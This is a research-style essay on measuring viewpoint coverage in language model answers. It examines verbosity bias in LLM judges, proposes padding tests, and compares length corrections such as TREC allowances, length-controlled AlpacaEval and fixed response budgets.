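A better explanation is that real answers differ in quality, and length matters only when the judge can't otherwise choose between them. Soumik designed the two answers in each expansion pair to be close to equal. But human raters had also called a tie in about 24% of the MT-Bench pairs he sampled. If a judge had a bias score of +0.40 on the tied pairs, and length had no relationship with its verdicts on the rest, the correlation would still be about 0.08.

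Something else must contribute. The expansions were nearly three times as long as the base answers, and judges may not respond to the smaller differences that are common in ordinary pairs. Longer answers in MT-Bench might also be slightly worse in other ways, which would offset a preference for length. And if the length difference always refers to the original presentation order but the verdicts come from both orders, a real preference would cancel out. Norman and colleagues plan to release every individual verdict, so other researchers should be able to check these possibilities.

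Neither study tested viewpoint coverage. The judges decided which answer was better overall, mostly on tasks with no range of political or moral positions to represent. A judge that favors long answers in such comparisons might still check a list of views accurately. The expansion pairs are more relevant to padding because they come closer to separating the effect of added words from the effect of added content. Their results are a good reason to test a coverage judge before trusting it, although 50 pairs are too few to show how large the bias is.

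### How well OvertonBench's judge matches people

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge viewpoint coverage by predicting how a participant would rate an answer, so that developers wouldn't need a new human study for every model. Their best judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt included the participant's own written opinion and examples of how the same participant had rated other answers to the question. To save money, they ran it only on the 15 political questions. They collected three predictions for each rating and used the rounded average.

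The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging a participant's ratings for the other seven answers, without looking at the eighth, did nearly as well, with an error of 0.70. The rank correlations with the real ratings were 0.66 for the judge and 0.64 for the simple average. Most of the judge's accuracy could therefore come from knowing how generous a participant is and what they think of chatbot answers in general, rather than from reading the eighth answer.

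If a judge relies mainly on a participant's other ratings, padding an answer may do little to raise its score, but the judge may also tend to miss a view that the other answers left out. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The main result is a mean rank correlation of 0.88 between OvertonScores from people and those from the judge. The team tested one model at a time, replacing its human ratings with the judge's predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Most of the ranking was therefore correct from the start, which made the test easier than having the judge rank eight new models.

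Replacing one model's score at a time in the table of published scores below gives a mean rank correlation of about 0.89, close to the reported figure. Comparing the two complete columns gives only 0.26.

| Model | Score from the judge | Score from people | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.329 | 0.226 | +0.103 |
| o4-mini | 0.299 | 0.358 | −0.059 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.292 | 0.282 | +0.011 |
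| DeepSeek R1 | 0.262 | 0.309 | −0.047 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.254 | 0.261 | −0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.226 | 0.289 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.224 | 0.219 | +0.005 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.197 | 0.268 | −0.071 |

(The paper's caption describes the differences as human minus predicted, but the printed values are predicted minus human, as labeled here. Some differ by 0.001 from a subtraction of the rounded scores.)

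The 0.26 figure is also imprecise. The human scores are close together and rest on 15 questions, so the human ranking is uncertain. But the figure better reflects the situation of a developer who wants to compare several new models and has no human ratings for any of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues sensibly recommend using the judge for an early selection of models, followed by a human study. They also used it to score three newer models: GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

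Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement. People ranked it seventh of eight, and the judge ranked it first. Without Claude, the rank correlation between the two columns rises from 0.26 to 0.68.

Verbosity bias may explain Claude's high score, but the paper doesn't show that length was the cause. The judge might equally have rewarded an even-handed tone, careful hedging or tidy formatting that participants found less convincing. Because coverage depends on a threshold, a judge that slightly overrates one model's answers can greatly overrate its coverage. If a group's average rating is 3.9 and the judge predicts 4.0, the position changes from uncovered to covered.

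Researchers could investigate this without recruiting anyone, because the team has released its dataset. They could run the judge on the same answers and check whether its errors grow with word count, both across models and among answers by the same model. A relationship that held within each model would be stronger evidence, because differences in style between models couldn't explain it.

### When a new prompt changes the question

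The validation applies to one judge, one prompt and one set of questions. When Fu and colleagues tested their own models on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they scored all 60 questions instead of the 15 political ones. The rank correlation of 0.88 therefore doesn't measure how well their scores would match human ratings.

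Any rewrite of the prompt also risks changing what the benchmark measures. Changing a few words can turn "Would this participant feel mostly represented?" into "Does the answer include this participant's view?" Even with the same reference positions and coverage formula, a single sentence that people who hold the view rated 2 could now get full credit. The new question restores the advantage that long answers have under containment, while the score keeps the name of a measure designed around people's reactions.

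The adjusted scores look high compared with the human ones. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 0.394 when Fu and colleagues explicitly told it to cover many perspectives, and 0.424 after their training. In the original study, the best of eight mostly much larger models, DeepSeek V3, scored about 0.41 with human raters. Explicit instructions and training may well have helped the small model, but the judge may also have been more lenient than people, and the published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Comparisons within the adjusted benchmark are safer because the same judge scored every model.

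### A paired test for any judge

An evaluator can test whether a judge rewards padding by changing one answer in two ways. The test builds on Soumik's expansion and truncation pairs, but both changed versions come from the same answer and are equally long.

1. Choose an answer and a reference position that it doesn't state.
2. Make a padded copy by adding, for example, 50 words that repeat or qualify views already in the answer.
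3. Make a second copy by adding 50 words that state the missing position. Put them in the same place and keep the tone and formatting the same.
4. Have people confirm that the padding adds no view and that the other addition introduces exactly one.
5. Score the original and both copies with the judge, without telling it which is which.

Write $S(A)$ for the judge's score for the original answer, $S(A_{\text{pad}})$ for the padded copy and $S(A_{\text{view}})$ for the copy with the new viewpoint. Two differences then describe the judge:

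$$\text{Padding effect}=S(A_{\text{pad}})-S(A)$$

$$\text{Viewpoint effect}=S(A_{\text{view}})-S(A_{\text{pad}})$$

For a containment judge, the padding effect should be 0, and the viewpoint effect should be $1/K$ on a question with $K$ reference positions, or about 0.17 with six positions. The viewpoint effect can't come from length alone because the two copies have the same length.

The table shows invented results for three judges, averaged over many answers that each state three of six positions.

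| Judge | Original | Padded copy | Copy with new viewpoint | Padding effect | Viewpoint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Judge A is accurate. Judge B raises the score by 0.15 when the answer gains a viewpoint, which is nearly the right amount, but the padded copy shows that most of the increase comes from length. Judge C's score changes little with padding, but it also barely changes when a viewpoint is added, so Judge C would be useless for measuring coverage. An evaluator who tested only one of the two copies could easily accept B or C.

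A containment test can be small. If padding causes a judge to credit one extra position in 20% of answers to six-position questions, it raises the average score by about 0.03. With 50 answers, the standard error would be about 0.009, small enough to detect that effect. The test should include several kinds of padding, because a judge that ignores a repetitive conclusion may still reward extra caveats or background. It also helps to have different models and people write the padding.

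Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, had a score of only +0.10. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If the new viewpoint gets its own bullet point and the padding doesn't, the test will partly measure the judge's preference for formatting.

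To test a judge that compares answers, the evaluator can show it the padded copy next to the original and expect a tie. The copy with the new viewpoint should beat both. The evaluator should show each pair in both orders and must let the judge declare a tie. Without that option, the judge has to choose between two equally pluralistic answers, and a slight preference for length could decide every case.

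Felt representation is harder to test, because new text can lower a rating for legitimate reasons. The evaluator should track people whose views were already in the answer separately from those whose view is new. A third copy would also be useful, with 50 words of added reasons for an existing view. Although this adds no new viewpoint, people who hold that view may feel better represented, and a judge that predicts their reaction should then raise its rating too.

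Only human ratings can establish how much a score should change with an answer's length, and collecting them takes many people. Each participant should see only one version of an answer, because they would recognize the next. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a change of 0.3 points takes about 250 people per version, all of whom hold the view in question. OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question, divided among all the views. A study could reach 250 by combining results from many questions, but it would then measure the average effect of length and might miss questions where padding helps one group and hurts another.

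## Normalizing coverage by length

A padding test shows whether a judge credits empty words, but even a perfect judge will usually find more positions in a longer answer. Researchers who already have answers of different lengths can try to correct the scores by dividing coverage by length, penalizing only the words beyond an allowance, or using regression to estimate what each model would have scored at a common length. All three methods have been used in other kinds of evaluation. None of the pluralism benchmarks described above appears to use them, so the coverage formulas in this section are proposals.

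### Dividing coverage by length

The simplest correction is a ratio:

$$\text{Coverage rate}=\frac{\text{Coverage}}{\text{Length}}$$

In the six-position example, coverage per statement falls from about 0.17 for a one-statement answer to 0.12 for 4 statements, 0.09 for 8 and 0.05 for 16. Each new statement adds less than the average of the earlier ones, so the average keeps falling. The same happens with any model whose gains shrink as it writes more, so a single-statement answer scores highest.

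Even a model that never repeats itself has this problem. It covers one new position with each of its first six statements, so its rate stays at 0.17 and it gets no credit for covering six positions instead of one. Any introduction or transition then lowers the fuller answer's rate below that of the one-position answer. A 25-word answer that states one position has a rate of 0.67 per 100 words, while a 200-word answer that states all six has a rate of 0.50. The one-sided answer scores higher, although a measure of Overton pluralism should reward the fuller one.

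Dividing by a number that levels off for very long answers can avoid this. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested several length corrections on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The division that worked best used a divisor of this kind, an S-shaped (logistic) function of the average difference in length. They found it performed "surprisingly well", but they preferred regression.

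For coverage, a similar correction would be

$$\text{Adjusted coverage}=\frac{\text{Coverage}}{2\,\text{logistic}\big((L-L_0)/T\big)}$$

where $L$ is the answer's length, $L_0$ is a reference length at which the score stays the same, and $T$ sets how quickly the correction grows. The table applies it to the six-position example with a reference length of 8 statements.

| Statements | Coverage | Adjusted, T = 8 | Adjusted, T = 4 |
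|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The single statement no longer scores highest, but which answer does now depends on the evaluator's choice of $T$. With $T=8$ the 8-statement answer scores highest, and with $T=4$ the 4-statement answer does, by a wide margin. All four answers come from the same model with the same range of views, so a good correction would give them similar scores. The adjusted score is also no longer a proportion, and a short answer with high coverage can score above 1.

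### An allowance for each position

A less drastic method allows each answer a certain amount of space for every position it covers and penalizes only the length beyond that. It has a precedent in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2003 TREC began scoring systems on definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", which call for several facts in one answer.

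Before that competition, Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* described a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers. Human assessors listed the facts an answer might contain, marked some as vital, and checked each answer against the list. Recall, the share of the vital facts that an answer includes, works much like coverage. It couldn't be the whole score, because a system could get perfect recall by returning the entire document collection. The natural check on this was precision, the share of an answer's facts that appear on the list, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer, so Voorhees used length as a crude substitute.

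The rule allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each matched fact. If $A$ is the total allowance and $L$ is the answer's length in the same characters, the official formula simplifies to

$$P=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L\le A\\ A/L & \text{if } L>A\end{cases}$$

The final score combined this substitute for precision, $P$, with recall, $R$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

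A higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. In 2003 $\beta$ was 5, a value that Voorhees called arbitrary.

For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one answer in the pilot contained two of the three vital facts and one other listed fact. Its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The table shows what it would have scored at three invented lengths.

| Length in characters | P | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 1 |
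|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

With $\beta=5$, the length penalty gave little reason to write shorter answers. An answer at twice its allowance lost less than 0.02, and one at ten times its allowance still kept about four-fifths of its score.

The competition showed the effect of this. BBN, whose system came first, also tested a baseline that returned up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the subject of the question, after removing some redundant ones. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) reports that this baseline scored 0.493 and beat every system except BBN's. BBN's best run scored 0.555 with an average of 2,059 characters per answer, while the paper's system scored 0.309 with an average of 620.

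*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) explains that the organizers concluded a $\beta$ of 5 favored recall too heavily and lowered it to 3 for 2004. Such a change can reorder systems even when their answers stay the same. In the pilot, lowering $\beta$ moved a terse system, with answers averaging about 165 characters, from fourth place to first. The wordiest system, at about 1,240 characters, fell from sixth to last.

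Scores with the length penalty were also noisy. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees reports that two systems in the 2003 competition had to differ by 0.1 in score for 95% confidence that one was better, and relatively few differed by that much.

### A coverage score with an allowance

To adapt the rule, let an answer of $L$ words cover $m$ of $K$ reference positions, and allow $a$ words for each covered position. The score is then

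$$\text{Penalized coverage}=\frac{m}{K}\times\min\left(1,\frac{am}{L}\right)$$

Multiplying coverage by the length penalty, instead of using the $F$ formula, leaves one setting to choose and makes the penalty easy to see. An answer within its allowance keeps its full coverage, and one at twice its allowance loses half. This fixes the main fault of the simple ratio. With an allowance of 50 words per position, the 25-word answer with one position scores 0.17 and the 200-word answer with all six scores 1.00.

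The next table compares four answers to a question with six positions.

| Answer | Coverage | Penalized, 50 words each | Penalized, 75 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words, three positions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 words, four positions | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 300 words, three positions plus padding | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| The padded answer, with one false credit | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

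Both allowances penalize padding, but they rank the second answer differently. It uses 150 more words than the first answer to cover one more position. It scores higher than the first answer with an allowance of 75 words per position, but lower with 50. Whether a reader would want the longer answer is a question of taste, so the evaluator has to defend the allowance.

The last row shows a worse problem. If a judge falsely credits the padded answer with a fourth position, coverage rises by 0.17, but penalized coverage rises by 0.19 or 0.29 because the false credit also increases the answer's length allowance. An allowance can therefore amplify the errors of a judge with verbosity bias, so it works best with a judge that has already passed a padding test.

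### Choosing the allowance

TREC's 100 characters are about 20 English words, enough for a fact such as a person's occupation. A view on gun control needs more room, especially if the answer gives a reason for it. For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants to state their own views in 75 to 300 characters, or about 12 to 50 words. That range is only a rough guide, because a length limit on a survey form isn't evidence of how much space a fair summary needs.

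Evaluators could also measure how much space each position needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple requests. The benchmark has 304 prompts, such as questions about capital cities, each with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. A model's excess is the number of characters beyond that baseline, or zero if its reply is shorter. They argue that without such a baseline, a measure would confuse necessary text with unnecessary text.

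Minimal answers are harder to agree on for contested questions. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, which could rule out most political questions. But an evaluator needs only a minimal statement of each position, not a minimal version of the whole answer. Writers could draft versions of a position at different lengths and have people who hold it rate them. The shortest version with an average rating of at least 4, OvertonBench's threshold, would set the length allowance for that position. A mixed position on gun control would probably get more words than a simple call for stricter laws.

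The total should also include a fixed amount for an introduction and for connecting the views. Otherwise, an answer that covers one position has to fit its introduction into that position's share, while an answer that covers six can take a little from each share.

The scoring should also avoid fully penalizing answers for reasonable views that are missing from the reference list. The formula above counts a paragraph on such a view entirely as excess. TREC handled a similar problem by letting non-vital facts increase the length allowance without increasing recall. A coverage benchmark could do the same for unlisted views, but someone would have to identify them, and the length rule was meant to avoid that kind of counting.

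Evaluators should set the length allowance before they see the models' scores, then also report the ranking at, say, half and double that allowance. If the order changes, they should say that the ranking depends on a preference about length. Counting characters is safer than counting tokens, the pieces of text that models process, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

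### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Regression estimates the relationship between length and score from the data, then predicts the score at a common length, so no one has to decide how many words a view should get. The best-known example in language model evaluation is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024.

The original AlpacaEval had 805 instructions. A model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answered all of them, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. The average probability was the model's win rate. Developers could raise it by making their models wordier, so Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been the same length. They modeled the judge's preference as

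$$q=\text{logistic}\left[\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right]$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The $\theta$ terms represent general quality. The $\phi$ term is the effect of the length difference, measured in standard deviations, $s$. The tanh function levels off, so the difference between long and very long matters less than that between short and medium. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the two models differently.

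The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model, so that a new entry doesn't change older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, as if the model and the baseline had written equally long answers.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

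Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, $\phi$ is 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. The predicted chance of winning is 68%. Step 3 removes the length term, which lowers the chance to 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for three of the models.

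| Model | Original: concise | Original: standard | Original: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Correcting for length nearly eliminated the prompt's effect for Mixtral but left a 12-percentage-point gap for Claude. Some of that gap may be real, because cutting an answer to the essentials can remove useful content.

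Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks, since the test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena may also reflect users' preferences about length and style.

Regression gave developers a new way to cheat: they could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the original win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which cut the inflated figure to 12.2%, still well above 3.7%, without noticeably affecting unmanipulated entries.

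*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) later identified a problem that can arise without cheating. The method needs both short and long answers from every model. If a model always writes at length, its data show little about how it would do with short answers, so the estimate relies on the assumed formula. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The paper suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers.

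The bias that motivated the correction may also have changed, although recent results from Norman and colleagues and from Soumik conflict. A length term fitted in 2024 therefore shouldn't be reused for a new judge.

### Adding length to OvertonBench's regression

OvertonBench already uses a regression to compare models. It explains the coverage of each answer with one term for the model and one for the question, so that a hard question doesn't count against the models that answered it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues allow for related errors among answers to the same question. Their regression has no term for length, but adding one is simple:

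$$\text{Coverage}_{m,x}=\alpha_m+\delta_x+\lambda\,\ell_{m,x}+\varepsilon_{m,x}$$

The term $\alpha_m$ varies by model and $\delta_x$ by question, $\ell_{m,x}$ is the length of the answer, and $\varepsilon_{m,x}$ is the residual. The coefficient $\lambda$ is how much coverage changes with answer length. After fitting the equation, an evaluator can set $\ell$ to the same length for every model and compare the predicted scores.

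Eight models each answer 60 questions once, giving 480 answers. The model terms absorb every difference in average length between models, so the estimate of $\lambda$ doesn't come from comparing wordy models with terse ones. The question terms likewise absorb differences in average length between questions. The estimate depends on the remaining variation, which comes from answers that are unusually long or short for both the model and the question.

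Two models and two questions are enough to show this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 words, coverage 0.40 | 400 words, coverage 0.60 |
| Model B | 300 words, coverage 0.45 | 300 words, coverage 0.45 |

From the first question to the second, A's answer grows by 200 words and its coverage rises by 0.20, while B's length and coverage stay the same, so the regression estimates $\lambda$ at 0.10 per 100 words. If B's coverage had risen by 0.10 with no change in length, the regression would have attributed half of A's gain to the question and estimated $\lambda$ at 0.05. If B always wrote 150 words more than A, the regression couldn't estimate $\lambda$ at all, no matter how many questions they answered.

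This leftover variation isn't random, because a model with five positions to present needs more words than a model with two. The number of views may therefore determine the length, rather than the reverse. If so, the estimate would exaggerate the effect of extra words alone.

Subject matter can cause a similar error. In the published results, o4-mini had the highest adjusted score on the 15 political questions but the second-lowest on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 ranked last on the political questions and first on the rest. If o4-mini also writes more about politics, the length term will include what may be a difference in how it handles political topics. Separate terms for each model on each set of questions would help.

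The logarithm of length fits expected coverage much better than length itself does. In the six-position example, going from 4 to 8 statements adds 0.21 to expected coverage, and going from 8 to 16 adds 0.16. A straight line would predict a second gain twice as large as the first, while a logarithmic curve would predict equal gains, since each step doubles the length.

AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient, based on 805 answers. OvertonBench has only 60 answers per model, so the equation above uses one coefficient for all eight models. Sharing a coefficient makes it harder for a single developer to manipulate the estimate, but it will correct some models too much and others too little if extra words add more coverage for some models than for others.

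Before adding anything to the regression, an evaluator should reproduce the published results. If every model has a score for every question and all scores count equally, question terms can't change the differences between the models' averages. But the published adjustment shrinks the gap between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 from 0.044 (0.433 vs. 0.389) to 0.013 (0.417 vs. 0.404). Some model-question pairs may be missing from the regression, or some answers may count more than others.

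Even a small length effect could matter, because the adjusted scores run only from 0.350 to 0.417. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 per 100 words. A model that scores 0.42 with an average of 400 words and one that scores 0.39 with an average of 250 would then have the same predicted score of 0.40 at 300 words. But the uncertainty is already large relative to the differences between models, and only Gemma 3 27B differed clearly from the average of the eight. An estimated length correction would add more error to each comparison.

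The sign of $\lambda$ is also uncertain, because human raters may like or dislike longer answers. Other researchers could estimate $\lambda$ from the public dataset.

### When the correction removes real viewpoints

The main objection to all of these corrections is that they can also remove credit for words that state new viewpoints. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable influence on the judge, which is reasonable when the aim is to stop developers from winning with wordy answers. When the aim is to measure pluralism, the same treatment can hide differences in the viewpoints covered, which matter to readers.

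Suppose one model covers three of six positions in 150 words and another covers all six in 300, with no padding in either answer. In the extreme case where the regression attributes the whole difference to length, both models get an adjusted score of 0.75 at 225 words. The second model loses its advantage, even though its additional 150 words gave the reader three more positions.

Adding the number of viewpoints to the regression as another control doesn't help. The score measures coverage of viewpoints, so holding their number fixed would remove nearly everything it measures. The evaluator needs an estimate of the judge's error alone, which the padding test can supply.

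Suppose that in a regression, coverage rises by 0.10 per 100 words, but padding raises the judge's score by only 0.03 per 100 words. The table shows two models' scores adjusted to 300 words, once for the whole effect of length and once for the effect of padding only.

| Model | Average length | Judge's score | Whole length effect removed | Padding effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 words | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
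| B | 400 words | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The full adjustment produces a tie. The narrower one removes only the part of B's lead that padding explains, reducing it from 0.20 to 0.14. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that added words make the judge more lenient at the same rate whether or not they are padding.

A single padding rate is also too simple, because padding inflates the score less when an answer omits fewer positions. If each omitted position is equally likely to get false credit, a rate of 0.03 for the answer with three positions falls to 0.01 for the answer with five. The test should therefore include answers with low, medium and high coverage, and the padding should be as long as the length differences the evaluator wants to correct.

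A more direct check is to have people delete the padding from a sample of real answers and then rerun the judge. If the score falls even though every view is still there, the drop is an error. This check doesn't rely on a formula's predictions, but it takes careful editing, and the editors may disagree about whether a caveat or an example is padding. The check also suits only containment judges, because deleting a caveat can change how well people feel represented.

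A researcher who wants to compare models at equal length should still remove the whole effect of length, so that B gets no credit for the views it added in its last 100 words. But regression is a weak way to make this comparison, because it predicts the coverage of answers that neither model wrote. If B had been limited to 300 words, it might have dropped its caveats and kept every position.

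## Comparing answers at a fixed response budget

Regression predicts how models would score at equal lengths. A more direct approach is to give every model the same response budget, a limit on answer length in words or tokens, and score what it writes. Evaluators can state the limit in the prompt, stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, truncate finished answers, or compare only answers that happen to be about the same length.

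| Method | What the model knows | What the comparison loses | How to check the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit in the prompt | The limit, before it starts writing | The model's usual length and style | Count the words in every answer |
| Hard token cap | Nothing, unless the prompt mentions the cap | Everything after the cap, often from mid-sentence | Count the answers that reached the cap |
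| Cutting finished answers | Nothing | Everything after the cut | Exact by design, but some answers may be shorter than the cut |
| Pairing answers of similar length | Nothing about the pairing | Answers without a partner | Compare the lengths within each pair |

A model told that it has 150 words can skip the introduction and give each view one sentence, while a model that isn't told may use the first 100 words for background. Stating the limit is the best way to measure how many views a model can fit into a given space, provided that the model stays within it.

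### How well models obey word limits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. Each task came with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction: write exactly this much, at most this much, or at least this much. For the "exactly" instruction, an answer whose length differs from the target by a proportion $d$ scores

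$$\text{Length score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The formula penalizes short answers more than long ones, because a user can delete extra text. An answer about 4% too short or 11% too long scores 80.

The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over all ten lengths. The last three also took part in OvertonBench.

| Model | Average deviation, "exactly" | Score, "exactly" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
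|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 54.3 | 96.7 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |

These averages underestimate performance at a budget of 150 words, because most models did much worse on the longest targets. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini consistently scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. With a 150-word target, a score of 70 corresponds to an answer of about 139 or 177 words.

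Zhang and colleagues trace many of the failures to models' inability to track how many words they have written. Some reasoning models partly made up for this by adjusting the length in the intermediate steps they write before answering. All of these models now have successors, which may count better, but newer models can still overrun a long limit, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in MA-Bench. An evaluator should count the words in every answer, even from models that have kept to limits before.

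Despite the high scores for "at most", answers under an upper limit can still differ in length, because a 60-word answer obeys a 150-word limit. Models also differ widely in how much they write by default. Borisov and colleagues found that, on prompts that needed only a short reply, the median excess length varied by about a factor of ten across 76 models. An upper limit shortens only the wordy models' answers.

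A word range works better. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked five open-weight models for Harry Potter fan fiction "in 200 to 250 words". They discarded every story outside that range and kept generating until each model had 2,000 acceptable stories at each of two randomness settings. They compared these with excerpts from human stories, also 200 to 250 words long.

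Discarding answers that exceed the limit can introduce its own bias. If a model usually runs over on questions where it finds many views, the remaining answers will tend to be those that cover fewer views. An evaluator should report how many answers each model needed before one fit, and keep the first that fits instead of the one with the highest coverage.

A lower limit can also cause padding. If a model has stated all the views it can find after 90 words and the prompt requires at least 130, it has to fill the other 40 without adding a view. The answers then have similar lengths but different amounts of padding, so the judge still needs to pass a padding test. Regression can correct for the small differences in length that a range allows.

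### Token caps and cut answers

A hard token cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, so no answer runs over, but many will end mid-sentence. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same cap can allow one model more words than another. With reasoning models, the cap may include hidden reasoning, and a model can use up its budget before it starts the answer.

If the prompt doesn't mention the cap, a capped answer is the opening of the answer the model would have written without it. Cutting finished answers gives the same result. A cap mainly saves money, while cutting afterward lets the evaluator use the same word count for every model, move the cut back to the end of a sentence, and compare the shortened answer with the full one.

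Both methods favor answers that state their views early. Suppose two 300-word answers each cover all six positions on a question. The first discusses the positions one after another, with 50 words for each. The second lists all six in the first 60 words and then goes into detail. After a cut at 150 words, the first answer has a coverage of 0.50 and the second still has 1.00, although the full answers contain the same six views. Cutting the closing summary from the video game answer by Fu and colleagues' model would remove only repetition.

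This order matters to a reader who stops after the first paragraph, and scoring a truncated answer measures it well. But truncation doesn't show what the first model would have written if limited to 150 words. That model could easily have given each position 25 words.

Cutting an answer can also change the meaning of what remains. An answer that presents the case for stricter gun control and then the case against it becomes one-sided if the cut falls between them. A person who felt represented by the full answer might not feel represented by its first half, so the human ratings in OvertonBench can't be reused for shortened versions. Only a containment judge can score the shortened answers without new participants.

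A token cap is still useful as a backup to a stated length limit. Yang and colleagues capped their stories at 360 tokens, somewhat more than 250 English words usually take. A story could reach the cap and still pass the word count only if it averaged at least 1.44 tokens per word. An evaluator can rule this out by checking whether each answer ended on its own or hit the cap.

### Pairing answers of similar length

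The best-known method of pairing is AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five baseline answers to each instruction instead of one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, the same paper that divided win rates into desirability and information mass. They had GPT-4 write one baseline answer in each of five length bands: 0 to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the baseline answer in the same band, so the tested model writes at its usual length and only the baseline has to follow a word limit.

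They tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called "quality enhancement", for detail, relevance and logic. The table shows these answers' win rates (%) against GPT-4's baseline answers. The length-controlled rates use the regression method of Dubois and colleagues.

| Prompt | Ordinary baseline: people | Ordinary baseline: judge | Length-controlled | Matched baseline: people | Matched baseline: judge |
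|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched baselines, the judge came within about 1.1 percentage points of people on all three prompts. But matching also changed people's verdicts, nearly tripling the win rate of the concise answers. People evidently also preferred longer answers, or the information in them.

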